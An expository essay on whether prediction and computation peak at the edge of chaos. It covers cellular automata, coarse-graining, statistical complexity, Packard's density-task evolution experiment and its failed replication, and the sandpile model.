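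The same holds for undecidability, the stronger result that no method can answer a given question about an automaton for every starting row. On an infinite row, rule 110 can run any computer program, so a method that answered every question about its long-run behaviour would solve the halting problem. This rules out a method that never fails, but a method could still succeed on all but one row in a billion. To learn how hard prediction usually is, researchers have to sample ordinary starting rows, as Langton did.

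A chaotic automaton can still be easy to compute. Rule 90 is strictly chaotic, yet after 1,024 steps a cell is 1 exactly when the cells 1,024 places to its left and right differed at the start. The same shortcut works when the number of steps is any power of two. A forecaster who knows the starting row perfectly can therefore skip the intermediate steps, but one wrong cell at the start can make the forecast wrong.

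Wolfram's early conjecture was that only class 4 rules are computationally irreducible, which would make prediction computationally hardest at the edge of chaos. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Wolfram also hypothesized that most class 3 and class 4 rules are irreducible. Rule 90 would then be an exception among chaotic rules, and computational difficulty would not set the edge of chaos apart.

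### Coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a forecaster can do better by giving up some detail. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of N, assigned each block a single coarse state, and looked for a simpler automaton that runs on the coarse states. They accepted a simplification only if it was exact, meaning that running the original for N steps and then grouping the cells always gives the same row as grouping first and running the simpler automaton for one step.

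Rule 146 is an example. It sets a cell to 1 if the cell's neighbourhood is 001, 100 or 111, and the resulting patterns look random enough to put it in class 3. Suppose we group the cells into blocks of three and mark a block 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. Three neighbouring 1s can arise only from five 1s in the same place one step earlier, so a block is 1 after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were 1 before. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, a simple rule under which runs of 1s shrink steadily from both ends. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed one block of the starting row, the disturbance spread without limit through the detailed pattern, but the history of the blocks did not change.

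The forecast is always correct but gives little information. On a random starting row, a given block is solid after three steps with probability 1/512 and after six steps with probability 1/32,768, so the coarse automaton mostly predicts no solid blocks. A more useful example is rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a three-state automaton that tracks open road, flowing traffic and jams.

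Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 elementary rules in this way. The 16 they could not simplify were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules obtained from them by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Rules 30, 45 and 106 are in class 3 and rule 154 is in class 2. None of the 16 is in class 4, where the edge-of-chaos claim implies the hardest rules to simplify should be. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the search covered small blocks and Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that more computing power would have let them simplify the rest.

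The simplifications also vary widely in value, and those of rule 110 are among the least useful. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced the 64 possible block states to 63. With blocks of twelve, they eliminated 1,131 of 4,096 states, or 28%. They also reduced rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step, but only by marking a pattern that rule 110 can never produce and then predicting that it won't appear. They call this result trivial. *Prediction* (2010) overstates their findings when it cites them as evidence that rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable from a coarse perspective.

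Israeli and Goldenfeld had more success with a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate every other automaton. Albert and Culik left parts of the rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with instructions to leave the cell unchanged, they could reduce the automaton to a four-state one in which nothing ever moves. This coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the rest. So a system can have features that are easy to forecast even if its details are undecidable.

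Israeli and Goldenfeld also explain why simplifications are so common. An elementary rule's table for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits to write out, but it is far from random, because a short program can generate it from the rule's original eight bits. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules reduced to a two-state automaton, compared with only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state automata. They conjecture, without proof, that nearly every automaton simplifies at a coarse enough scale, and their numerical tests fit this. They conclude that undecidability is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, because physicists rarely want all the details.

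### Averages and large events

Averages are easy to forecast deep in chaos. At r = 4 the logistic map spends about 20% of its time above 0.9, whatever typical value it starts from. A forecaster who can't predict the exact state at step 1,000,000 can still say there is about a 20% chance that x is above 0.9. The average of x is 1/2, and successive values are uncorrelated, so the average over 10,000 steps is usually within 0.004 of 1/2, as it would be for independent draws. Similarly, *Prediction* describes a room's roughly 10^25 air molecules, each on a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature and pressure are steady.

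At a critical point, averages can settle very slowly. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disturbs the alignment. In two dimensions the critical temperature is about 2.269, in units of the coupling strength between neighbours. Below it most spins agree, and above it the grid has no overall direction. Feldman and colleagues note that correlations between distant spins fall off as a power of distance at the critical temperature and exponentially at every other temperature. Large patches of aligned spins therefore form and dissolve slowly at the critical temperature. If a simulation updates one spin at a time, the number of sweeps (one update per spin on average) needed to reach a largely independent pattern grows somewhat faster than the square of the grid's width. A grid ten times as wide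 therefore needs more than a hundred times as many sweeps for an equally reliable average over time.

Averages can settle slowly away from critical points, and they settle quickly at some critical points. When Feldman and colleagues simulated spins that prefer to point in opposite directions, they had to update each spin 200,000 times before taking data, partly because some of these systems have very long transients at low temperature, deep in the ordered regime. Chance then determined which of several ordered patterns such a system ended up in. The logistic map at the onset of chaos runs through its bands in a fixed order, so its averages settle even faster than at r = 4. Averages are hardest to predict at the edge for large systems of interacting parts with a second-order transition, which is a narrower claim than premise 4.

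Predicting large events is a separate problem. In a chaotic system, a forecaster may know how often they happen but still see each one coming only a few steps ahead. At a critical point, small disturbances sometimes grow into system-wide ones. Telling early on which ones will grow resembles the freezing problem, and researchers usually use sandpile models, discussed below, to test whether it can be done.

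### The memory a predictor needs

Two histories of a system are equivalent for a forecaster if they give the same odds for everything that could come next. A perfect predictor only has to remember which group of equivalent histories it is in. Crutchfield and his colleagues call these groups causal states. If the system is in causal state i with probability pᵢ, its statistical complexity is

C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

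which is the average number of bits about the past that the best possible predictor must store.

A fair coin has one causal state, since no history affects the next toss, so C = 0. A sequence that repeats after p steps has p causal states, one for each position in the cycle, and C = log₂ p. If a 1 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal odds but a 0 is always followed by 1, the predictor needs two states, "the last digit was 1" (probability 2/3) and "the last digit was 0" (probability 1/3), and C ≈ 0.92 bits. *The Calculi of Emergence* (Crutchfield, 1994) describes a general pattern in which ideal randomness has zero statistical complexity, simple repetition has little, and complex processes lie between randomness and repetition.

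The memory needed to predict the logistic map grows by one bit each time its period doubles. Crutchfield and Young (1990) found in *Computation at the Onset of Chaos* that their finite-state predictive models become infinitely large at the transition to chaos. Crutchfield reports the same for a different route to chaos, in which two oscillations whose frequencies have an irrational ratio combine.

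The digits that the map produces at the onset of chaos make clear what the infinite memory is for. Recording 1 for values above 1/2 and 0 for the others, as before, and starting from the map's highest value, one gets

1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 …

Every digit in an odd position is 1, so a predictor that stores one bit, whether the position is odd or even, can forecast half the digits with certainty. With a second bit it can also forecast positions 2, 6, 10 and so on, which are always 0. With a third it can forecast positions 4, 12, 20 and so on, which are always 1. Each additional bit halves the share of digits that remain uncertain, so ten bits leave one in 1,024 uncertain.

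Extra memory always improves the forecast at the onset of chaos. In an ordered system with period 8, memory beyond three bits adds nothing, and for the coin-like digits at r = 4 no amount helps. The edge is special in this sense. But the entropy rate at the onset is zero, so with enough memory a predictor can get arbitrarily close to perfect forecasts. That makes it odd to call a system at the onset the hardest to predict.

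The infinite memory also depends on the kind of predictor. The whole sequence can be generated by starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 11. A forecaster who knows this rule and the current position can work out any digit by counting how many times 2 divides its position number. Crutchfield and Young found finite descriptions of this type, based on rules for rewriting strings, where finite-state models had failed. Crutchfield argues more generally that how complex something seems to an observer depends on the observer's memory, data and class of models.

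Just inside the chaotic regime, memory and randomness trade off. At certain values of the tent map's parameter, chaotic bands merge in pairs, and Feldman and colleagues give an exact relation there between the entropy rate h and the excess entropy E:

E = −log₂ h

Excess entropy (E) is the information that the past shares with the future, and a perfect predictor must store at least that much. At a ≈ 1.41, the entropy rate is 1/2 bit and E is 1 bit. At a ≈ 1.09, they are 1/8 bit and 3 bits, and at a ≈ 1.0007, they are 1/1,024 bit and 10 bits. This minimum memory grows without limit as the map approaches order, but only by one bit each time the entropy rate halves.

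### Whether complexity always peaks at the edge

Results like these encouraged the hope that structure and randomness would be related in all systems by a single curve, low at both ends with a peak at the edge of chaos. Feldman and colleagues tested this by calculating excess entropy and entropy rate for several kinds of system. They found no universal curve, and the diagrams for different kinds of system did not resemble each other.

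In the two-dimensional Ising model, excess entropy did peak near the critical temperature, as expected. On a grid of 100 by 100 spins, the peak was at about 2.42, above the exact critical value of 2.27, as is normal for a small grid. The logistic map also fits in part, since its excess entropy diverges at the onset of chaos. But in its chaotic regime, the same entropy rate can occur with many values of excess entropy, so randomness alone does not determine structure. Feldman and colleagues put the onset at r ≈ 3.5926, which is actually where four chaotic bands merge into two, but this does not affect the comparison.

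Feldman and colleagues found no sharp peak in excess entropy when they drew 1,000 cellular automata at random from the 4.3 billion two-state rules with a five-cell neighbourhood. The highest excess entropy declined as the entropy rate rose. They give two reasons why Langton and his co-workers had seen a transition. Langton's group measured only the entropy of single cells and the mutual information of pairs, and these limited measures impose a shape on the diagram. The group also sampled rules by sweeping λ, which overrepresents the more complex ones.

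Their own sample is also biased. A table of 32 random entries is usually close to half 1s, and about 95% of such rules have λ between 0.34 and 0.66, so the sample contains few rules from the region where a transition from order to chaos would be most likely to appear. The results show that the typical automaton of a given randomness has no special amount of structure, but structure could still peak along a path from order to chaos through the space of rules.

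A simpler counterexample involves no transition. In a sequence where every fifth digit is 1 and the others are fair coin tosses, the entropy rate is 0.8 bits per digit, close to the maximum, but a predictor has to track its position in the cycle of five, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. A strictly repeating cycle of five requires the same 2.32 bits, with no randomness. Feldman and colleagues found a family of such processes, with high structure at every intermediate level of randomness. Complexity therefore has to vanish only when a system is completely random, contrary to the common assumption that it must vanish as randomness increases.

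Transfer entropy measures how much knowing the rest of a system improves the forecast of one part, such as a single spin, beyond what that part's own past reveals. In *Information flow in a kinetic ising model peaks in the disordered phase*, Barnett, Lizier and colleagues conjectured that transfer entropy generally peaks on the disordered side of a transition, whereas mutual information peaks at the transition itself. They verified this for the two-dimensional Ising model. *Anatomy of a Spin* (2015) puts the transfer entropy peak at a temperature of about 2.354, roughly 4% above the critical temperature, and reports a peak in a different measure at apparently the same temperature. Deng, Wu and Guo confirmed the result with a generalized version of transfer entropy in *Rényi Information flow in the Ising model with single-spin dynamics* (2014).

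*Information Flow in First-Order Potts Model Phase Transition* (2018) gives an explanation, using a generalization of the Ising model in which spins can have more than two states. Information flows only along the boundaries between clusters of like spins. As the temperature falls, neighbours influence each other more strongly but the total length of boundary shrinks, so total flow peaks above the transition. The peak approached the critical temperature only when the transition was strongly first-order (abrupt). *Synergy as a warning sign of transitions* (2019) finds that synergy, the information that two neighbouring spins give about a third only when taken together, also peaks in the disordered phase. A system cooling towards order would therefore pass the peak before the transition, which could make synergy useful as an early warning.

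Barnett and colleagues' pattern isn't universal either. Brown, Bossomaier and Barnett (2018), in *Information Flow in Finite Flocks*, simulated moving animals that align with their neighbours, with some noise. Over short observation times, the total flow of information peaked at the transition. Over long ones, it stayed about constant through the whole ordered regime, from the transition down to very low noise, with no peak near the transition.

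The table shows how hard each of the four tasks typically is in each regime, for the systems discussed above.

| Task | Order | Edge of chaos | Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact later state | Easy: errors die out or stay small | Moderate: errors grow slowly, and in the logistic map they stay bounded | Hardest: errors grow exponentially |
| Final fate | Usually easy: a short run gives the answer | Hardest: transients are long and their length is unknown in advance | Easy on long rows: the system won't settle in any practical time |
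| Averages and the next large event | Averages are usually easy, though some systems settle slowly | Averages are slow to settle in large interacting systems; large events have no typical size | Averages are easy; the timing of single events is predictable only a few steps ahead |
| Memory needed for the best forecast | Small: log₂ p bits for a cycle of p steps | Unlimited for finite-state predictors at the onset of chaos in the logistic map | None for coin-like behaviour, but substantial if some structure remains |

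## Packard's evolution experiment and its failed replication

Packard tested premise 3, that selection moves systems to the boundary between order and chaos, by evolving rule tables and checking where they ended up. In *Adaptation Toward the Edge of Chaos* (1988), he reported that the tables gathered at the boundary. His result also seemed to support premise 2, because he had selected the tables for their ability to compute something. In 1993 Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield repeated the experiment and got a different result.

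### The density task

Packard chose the density task because it is hard for a cellular automaton and easy to score. The automaton starts from a row of 0s and 1s and must settle to all 1s if more than half the cells start as 1, and to all 0s otherwise. An odd number of cells rules out ties.

An ordinary computer program would count the 1s, but a cellular automaton has no counter. Counting to 149 takes eight bits of memory, while each cell holds one bit and, in Packard's version, responds only to itself and three cells on each side. The cells therefore have to combine information from the whole row. Mitchell and colleagues consider the task nontrivial for this reason and because the memory required grows with the row's length.

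The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the state that most of its seven-cell neighbourhood holds, fails because the row freezes into solid blocks, much as it did under the three-cell majority rule. The rule provides no way to determine which of two neighbouring blocks should replace the other. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, tested this rule on 10,000 random rows of 149 cells, and its success rate was 0.000.

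A better rule, known as GKL, already existed. Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin had published it in 1978 as part of their work on reliable computation. A cell that is 0 takes the majority state among itself and the cells one and three places to its left. A cell that is 1 does the same with the cells one and three places to its right. A 0 therefore becomes a 1 in 16 of its 64 possible neighbourhoods, and a 1 remains a 1 in 48 of 64. In total, 64 of the table's 128 entries are 1, so λ = 1/2.

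When a block of 0s lies to the left of a block of 1s, the border between them stays put under this rule. When the 1s are on the left, a checkerboard grows from the border by one cell per step in each direction. Here is a stretch from a longer row:

```
start    1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
step 1   1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
step 2   1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 3   1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
```

The checkerboard fully replaces the shorter of the two blocks first. The longer block then replaces the checkerboard at three cells per step, which is fast enough to catch its far edge and eliminate it. The same process repeats between larger and larger regions until one state fills the row.

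Mitchell and colleagues measured a score of about 0.98 for the GKL rule on rows whose share of 1s varies evenly from 0 to 1. Capcarrère and Sipper (2001) report in *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* that the rule is right only about 81.5% of the time on rows made by tossing a fair coin for each cell. Coin-toss rows are much harder because most of them are close to a tie. With 149 cells, about two-thirds of them have between 46% and 54% 1s, and all of GKL's mistakes in Mitchell and colleagues' tests came on close cases.

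### What Packard did

Packard evolved rules with two states and a seven-cell neighbourhood. To locate the boundary between order and chaos, he separately sampled many random tables at each value of λ and averaged their spreading rates, the speeds at which a one-cell change spreads. The average was zero near both ends of the λ range and highest in the middle. He took the transitions to be the regions around λ = 0.23, where the average rose, and λ = 0.83, where it fell.

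The transition positions of 0.23 and 0.83 are rough, since with two states they should be equally far from 1/2 and they aren't. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a formula by Li, Packard and Langton that gives about 0.146 for the point where changes begin to spread.

The genetic algorithm began with random rule tables spread evenly over all values of λ. In each generation it ran every rule on a set of random rows whose share of 1s varied evenly from 0 to 1. A rule's score on one row was the fraction of cells that had the right state at the end. If the right answer was "all 1s" and 90% of the cells were 1, the rule scored 0.9. Its fitness was its average score over all the rows. Offspring of the better rules replaced some of the worst. To keep the population varied, the algorithm also lowered the fitness of any new rule that closely resembled an existing one.

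In early generations of Packard's experiment, some rules scored well by flipping the whole row between all 0s and all 1s at every step, because the row often happened to be in the correct state when the algorithm checked it. Packard therefore scored each rule over several of its last steps instead of one.

After 100 generations, the rules had clustered around λ = 0.23 and λ = 0.83. Each run produced only one of these clusters, and both appeared when Packard merged the runs. He argued that rules near the transition to chaos can "selectively communicate information" through complex structures, which makes computation possible, and that evolution tends to select such rules when a task requires computation.

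### The replication

Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain every detail of the original, such as the exact population size and mutation rate. They chose values that seemed reasonable and found that small changes to them did not alter the overall result. Their main experiment had these settings:

- Rule tables of 128 digits, as in the original, and rows of 149 cells joined into a circle.
- A population of 100 tables, with starting values of λ spread evenly from 0 to 1.
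- A fresh set of 300 starting rows in each generation, with the share of 1s spread evenly and exactly half the rows having a majority of 1s.
- In each generation, the 50 best tables survived unchanged. Recombination and mutation produced the other 50, with an average of 3.8 flipped digits in each.
- 30 separate runs of 100 generations.

The exact half-and-half split prevents an early bias. At the start every rule scores close to 0.5, and the algorithm keeps the top half of the population however small the differences are. If 51% of the rows had a majority of 1s, a rule that turned everything to 1 would be right 51% of the time, and a rule that turned everything to 0 only 49%. That advantage could push the whole population toward high λ, and the effect could last well into later generations. To deal with the flipping rules, Mitchell and colleagues stopped each rule after a random number of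 steps, 320 on average.

The final populations looked very different from Packard's. The rules clustered around λ = 0.43 and λ = 0.57, with a dip at 1/2. All of them lay between about 0.33 and 0.67, so none were around 0.23 or 0.83. Packard's final generation had some rules at every level of λ, and its peaks were about four times as far from 1/2. As in his experiment, each run settled on one side of 1/2, with 14 of the 30 runs ending on the low side and 16 on the high side.

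The best rules reached a fitness of 0.93 to 0.95 at nearly every value of λ where rules survived, and the average was about 0.8. No evolved rule matched GKL's 0.98.

### Drift and the other controls

In the most informative control, Mitchell and colleagues removed selection by choosing the 50 surviving tables at random, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. By generation 10 the population had largely moved to the region around λ = 1/2, and the cluster there kept tightening.

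The reason is the number of possible tables. The λ of a table made of 128 random digits has an average of 1/2 and a standard deviation of

√(0.25 / 128) ≈ 0.044

so 0.23 is about six standard deviations below the average. Fewer than one random table in a billion has a λ that low.

Mutation tends to move a table's λ toward 1/2. If 23% of a table's entries are 1s, a random flip turns a 0 into a 1 about 77% of the time. A table that receives 3.8 flips therefore gains about two 1s on average, which raises its λ by about 0.016. Recombination has a similar effect, because the offspring of a table of mostly 0s and a table of mostly 1s usually have a λ between those of their parents.

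Drift therefore cannot explain Packard's peaks. Something in his algorithm must have kept the population away from 1/2 despite drift's steady pull towards it, possibly a real advantage for rules near the transition. Drift does explain part of the replication, however. Until about generation 35, the runs with selection looked much like those without it, except that the tables gathered around 1/2 sooner. The closeness of the evolved rules to 1/2 is therefore weak evidence that selection favours such rules. The dip at 1/2 and the peaks on either side are better evidence of selection, since they never appeared in the runs without it.

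Drift also inflated the number of rules in the middle. Many of the rules near 1/2 in the last generation were new offspring that had not yet gone through selection. When Mitchell and colleagues counted only the 50 best rules from each run, the middle of the distribution was half as high.

They also varied several other parts of the experiment:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No credit for a partly correct row | Two peaks around 1/2 again; best rules still about 0.95 |
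| New tables had to differ from the 50 survivors in at least 30% of their digits on average (20 runs) | Almost the same distribution of λ |
| 300 generations instead of 100 (16 of the runs) | No higher fitness and no significant change in the distribution |
| Parents drawn only from the 50 best tables, as in Packard's version | No significant difference, except that evolution took a slightly different time |

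The test makes it unlikely that requiring new tables to be different explains Packard's peaks. This had seemed a likely explanation because his algorithm had a similar feature and the first version of the replication did not. Mitchell and colleagues also compared the genetic algorithm with a simple search that repeatedly makes the best single improvement it can find. With the same number of fitness tests, the genetic algorithm reached much higher fitness, so unusually weak searching does not explain why it failed to find a rule as good as GKL.

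### Why the density task favours λ near one half

The task treats 0s and 1s alike, so Mitchell and colleagues argue that good rules should have about as many 1s as 0s in their tables. If a table has more 0s, the rule must reduce the number of 1s in some rows of cells where 1s are the majority. If 0s then become the majority, the row will probably settle to all 0s, which is the wrong answer.

The argument is informal, but a construction from Capcarrère and Sipper makes it exact for a rule table with λ far from 1/2. There is a circular row of 128 cells in which each of the 128 possible seven-cell patterns occurs exactly once. Half of its cells are 1s. After one step, the new row contains each entry of the rule table exactly once, so its share of 1s is λ. For a table with 29 ones (λ ≈ 0.23), the row goes from 64 ones to 29. Changing one 0 in the starting row to a 1 gives that row 65 ones, a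 majority. The change affects at most seven cells in the next row, which therefore has at most 36 ones. Each row of a cellular automaton depends only on the one before it, so both rows must lead to the same final state. The correct final state is all 1s for the starting row and all 0s for the next one, so the rule must misclassify one of them.

This proves that such a rule makes mistakes, but Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state cellular automaton performs the task perfectly, as Fukś reports in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*. According to *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem*, every candidate rule misclassifies even some rows that consist almost entirely of one state.

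Capcarrère and Sipper avoided this impossibility by loosening the task so that the automaton only has to reach a row from which the answer is easy to read, instead of filling the row with the winning state. They proved that a perfect rule for this version must never change the number of 1s in the row and must have a λ of exactly 1/2.

For the first proof, suppose that one step of a perfect rule changes the number of 1s in some row by p. If we join k copies of the row into a circle, one step changes the number of 1s by kp, which can be as large as we like unless p is zero. But Capcarrère and Sipper also show that a perfect rule can never change the number of 1s by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the size of the neighbourhood and not on the length of the row. So p must be zero. The second result follows from the 128-cell row, which starts with half its cells as 1s and has a share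 λ of 1s after one step. Since the share can't change, λ = 1/2.

The traffic model, rule 184, meets both conditions. If cars occupy fewer than half the cells, they eventually spread out until no two are adjacent. If they occupy more than half, eventually no two empty cells are adjacent. Fukś showed that switching to the majority rule at this point completes the original task perfectly, because the majority rule then fills the row with the majority state. Both rules have λ = 1/2. Perrotin, Balbi and Ruivo (2024) found another solution, which updates the cells one after another and lets them pass through additional states. So whether a cellular automaton can do the task perfectly depends on which kinds of automaton the experimenter allows.

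In 1993, Mitchell and colleagues expected the best λ to depend on the task's threshold, so that testing whether more than a quarter of the cells are 1s would favour a different value. Capcarrère and Sipper later proved that λ must be 1/2 for any threshold, but only for perfect rules under their looser version of the task. Evolved rules are imperfect and have to fill the row, so the proof does not apply to them, and the informal 1993 argument may still be right.

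A rule also doesn't need a λ very close to 1/2 to do well. In the replication, rules with λ of 0.38 and 0.59 were as fit as any that evolved. The seven-cell majority rule has a λ of exactly 1/2 and fails on almost every difficult row. The symmetry argument makes it unlikely that the best rules lie near 0.23, but λ is a poor guide to how good a rule is among those closer to the middle.

### Why two peaks appeared

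The dip at exactly λ = 1/2 is surprising if good rules should have λ near 1/2 and drift leads there too. Mitchell and colleagues traced the dip to four stages, or "epochs," that occurred in nearly every run.

In the first epoch, all the rules are random and score about 0.5. Those with λ near 0 or 1 do slightly better because they classify every row on one side correctly and get a little partial credit on the other.

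The second epoch usually begins within ten generations, when the algorithm finds a table that sends most neighbourhoods with a majority of 0s to 0 and most with a majority of 1s to 1. Fitness rises to between 0.6 and 0.7. Recombination makes such tables easy to find. The first half of the table contains the neighbourhoods that begin with 0, which tend to have more 0s, so swapping halves can join a good first half to a good second half. These tables have λ close to 1/2.

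The third epoch usually begins by generation 20, when one of two kinds of successful rule appears. One kind, with λ below 1/2, turns most rows to 0s but expands any large enough block of 1s until it fills the row. The other kind does the reverse and has λ above 1/2. Fitness jumps to between 0.75 and 0.85, since a row with many 1s is more likely to contain a large block of them. The first successful version spreads through the population, so each run ends up on one side of 1/2. In the fourth epoch, small improvements bring the best fitness to between 0.90 and 0.95, usually by generation 40, and progress stops.

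Mitchell and colleagues call this symmetry breaking, because the task treats 0s and 1s alike but the evolved rules do not. A low λ helps a rule that expands blocks of 1s because the rule then rarely creates such a block by accident, which would lead to a wrong answer. A rule with λ = 1/2 lacks this protection. There are also far more rule tables at λ = 1/2 than elsewhere, so a search there has to go through many more that offer no improvement.

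Expanding blocks is a shortcut whose success depends on the length of the row. The 1996 review gives an example rule with λ ≈ 0.40 that expands any block of at least seven adjacent, or almost adjacent, 1s. A row of 149 cells set by coin tosses contains seven adjacent 1s about 44% of the time, so finding a block is some evidence about the majority. In a row of 999 cells, the chance is about 98%. The rule then turns almost every row to all 1s, so it should be right about half the time. Its measured success rate at that length was 0.503.

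The distance of the peaks from 1/2 thus results from a shortcut that worked for rows of one length under one scoring method. Neither the peaks nor the dip has any evident connection to a transition between order and chaos.

### Better rules from later runs

Later runs sometimes got past the shortcut. The 1996 review covers 300 runs with a modified genetic algorithm that kept only the 20 best rules in each generation and gave no partial credit. Most runs again ended with rules that expanded blocks, but in several the algorithm found rules that, like GKL, compare distant regions using moving signals. Mitchell and colleagues call these signals particles. They tested the rules below on 10,000 coin-toss rows at each length. The values of λ come from counting the 1s in the published tables.

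| Rule | λ | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-cell majority | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Evolved, expands blocks of 1s | 0.40 | 0.652 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Evolved, uses particles | 0.49 | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.714 |

The particle rule performs better at every row length, and its performance drops much less on long rows. It is also much closer to λ = 1/2, as expected from the symmetry argument, but two evolved rules are not strong evidence.

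In this rule's history, a feature that was useless at first later became useful. In generation 8, the best rule already produced a checkerboard between regions of 0s and 1s. When Mitchell and colleagues altered its table to remove the checkerboard, its fitness did not change. Later mutations adjusted the speeds of the borders. In generation 16, the border between a block of 1s and a block of 0s still drifted by half a cell per step, so the smaller block sometimes outlasted the larger one. By generation 18 the border stood still, and the comparison of block sizes became more reliable.

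A defender of Packard could argue that particles are the sort of structure Langton expected at the edge of chaos, since they are localized, move and collide, and carry information over long distances. On this view, evolution did reach the edge, and λ was the wrong way to locate it. The argument has some force, because λ is a poor guide to what any individual rule does. But a rule can do the density task well only if information crosses the whole row, so it must take longer to settle on longer rows. The task would therefore produce long transients whether or not evolution generally favours the edge. GKL, which the particle rule resembles, is also orderly by the measure Packard used, the spreading of small changes, because it wipes out any small island of 1s in a row of 0s.

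### What the replication leaves open

Mitchell and colleagues did not find out why their results differed from Packard's. They learned from him that his algorithm regularly added new random rules at various values of λ and had a much higher mutation rate than theirs. They suggested that this randomness slowed the search and kept the population from converging near λ = 1/2.

This can explain why a population stays spread out, but it less easily explains two peaks. More mutation pulls rule tables toward λ = 1/2, and adding random rules at various values of λ should flatten the distribution. Mitchell and colleagues mention two effects that could have combined with the randomness, the slight advantage of extreme values of λ in the first generation and the symmetry breaking they saw in their own experiments, but they tested neither combination. Packard also did not publish the fitness of the rules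 at each value of λ, so we can't know whether the rules in his peaks performed the task well.

Packard does not seem to have published a reply, although Mitchell and colleagues thank him for helpful discussions. David Ackley, a computer scientist who followed the episode at the time, describes it in *Life and Computation* as ordinary scientific progress, in which Langton's conjecture led to Packard's supporting example and then to a failed replication that suggested alternatives. He considers Packard's contribution key.

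Shalizi's note, *The Edge of Chaos*, describes the replication as a negative result for the claim that the edge is especially good for computation. Mitchell and colleagues claimed a little less. They considered it false that any rule capable of complex computation must have λ near a critical value, since GKL has λ = 1/2. They thought a claim about the average rule at each value of λ was too vague to test until someone properly defined "average behaviour" and "edge of chaos". They concluded only that the published experimental support for a link between computation and critical values of λ had failed to replicate, and did not claim to have disproved a link between computation and transitions in general. They thought that evolving systems might well need some properties of a transition to become more complex.

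### Four tests for a claim of evolution to the edge

The two experiments suggest four conditions that evidence for premise 3 should meet:

1. Researchers locate the boundary independently of where the population ends up.
2. A control without selection does not end up in the same place.
3. Systems at the boundary are fitter than adapted systems away from it.
4. The result holds for more than one task.

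Packard partly met the first condition, because he found his critical regions by measuring random tables. But an evolved table is not random, and GKL is orderly at a value of λ where the average random table is most chaotic. A better test would measure the spreading rates of the evolved rules themselves, which neither Packard nor Mitchell and colleagues reported.

The control without selection matters most when drift alone would move a population to the proposed boundary. If the critical value had been 1/2, every population in the replication would have moved toward it, including those without selection. Packard's regions were far from 1/2, so a population without selection would almost certainly not have gathered in those regions.

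Neither experiment shows how fitness varies with λ. Packard did not report fitness by λ. In the replication, no rules survived around λ = 0.23 or 0.83, so there were no adapted rules there to compare with the others. That these rules disappeared suggests they were worse, but drift also removes them. An experimenter could settle this by confining separate populations to narrow bands of λ, evolving each for the same number of generations and comparing the best rule from each band.

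An experiment with a single task cannot show whether rules evolve toward the boundary because it has a general advantage or because that task favours those values of λ. The density task favours λ near 1/2 because of its symmetry, so it is a poor test of whether computation in general favours 0.23. A task with a different symmetry could favour a value that happens to be near a transition, and the evolved rules would then seem to confirm the claim even though they evolved there because of the task's symmetry. The 1996 review includes a second task, in which the whole row must end up alternating between all 0s and all 1s from any starting state. The genetic algorithm found rules for this task that also use particles, but Mitchell and colleagues do not report the rules' λ values or distances from a transition.

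## Sandpiles and critical states reached without selection

A system's own dynamics can lead it to a boundary without selection or drift. The standard example is the sandpile model, which the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. It settles into a state that resembles a critical point, although nothing in it reproduces, competes or receives a score. If a market or a brain shows signs of criticality, selection is only one possible explanation.

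### The toppling rule

The model is a square grid with some number of grains on each site. Each step adds one grain to a random site. A site with four or more grains topples, losing four grains, one to each of its four neighbours. Sites at the edge have fewer neighbours, so some of their grains fall off the grid. Toppling continues until no site has more than three grains, and then the next step begins.

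Here is a complete pile of nine sites, with a new grain landing in the middle:

```
start     grain added   1 toppling   3 topplings
1 3 0        1 3 0        1 4 0         2 0 2
2 3 3        2 4 3        3 0 4         3 2 0
0 1 2        0 1 2        0 2 2         0 2 3
```

The middle site topples and brings the site above it and the site to its right up to four grains. Both topple, and each loses one grain over the edge and returns one to the middle. The avalanche has a size of three topplings, and the pile shrinks from 16 grains to 14. If the new grain had landed on any of the six sites with fewer than three grains, nothing would have toppled.

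When two sites are both ready to topple, the pile ends up the same whichever topples first. This is true of every avalanche in the model, so mathematicians call the model "abelian".

### How feeding and loss balance

An empty grid is far from critical, because most grains stay where they land. As the grid fills, more sites hold three grains, and each toppling is more likely to set off others.

*Driving Sandpiles to Criticality and Beyond* (Fey, Levine and Wilson, 2009) describes a widely accepted account, by Dickman, Muñoz, Vespignani and Zapperi, of how a sandpile reaches a critical state. While the pile is quiet, each new grain raises its density, the average number of grains per site. During an avalanche, grains fall off the edge and the density drops. A sparse pile therefore gains grains and an overfull one loses them, which should hold the density near the lowest value at which avalanches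 can keep going.

The same balance determines the average avalanche size. In the long run, one grain must leave for each grain that arrives. Grains can leave only at the edge, and each toppling moves them one site, so wide piles need many topplings per grain. The average grows roughly with the square of the width, from about 5 topplings per added grain on a 10-by-10 grid to about 365 on a 100-by-100 grid.

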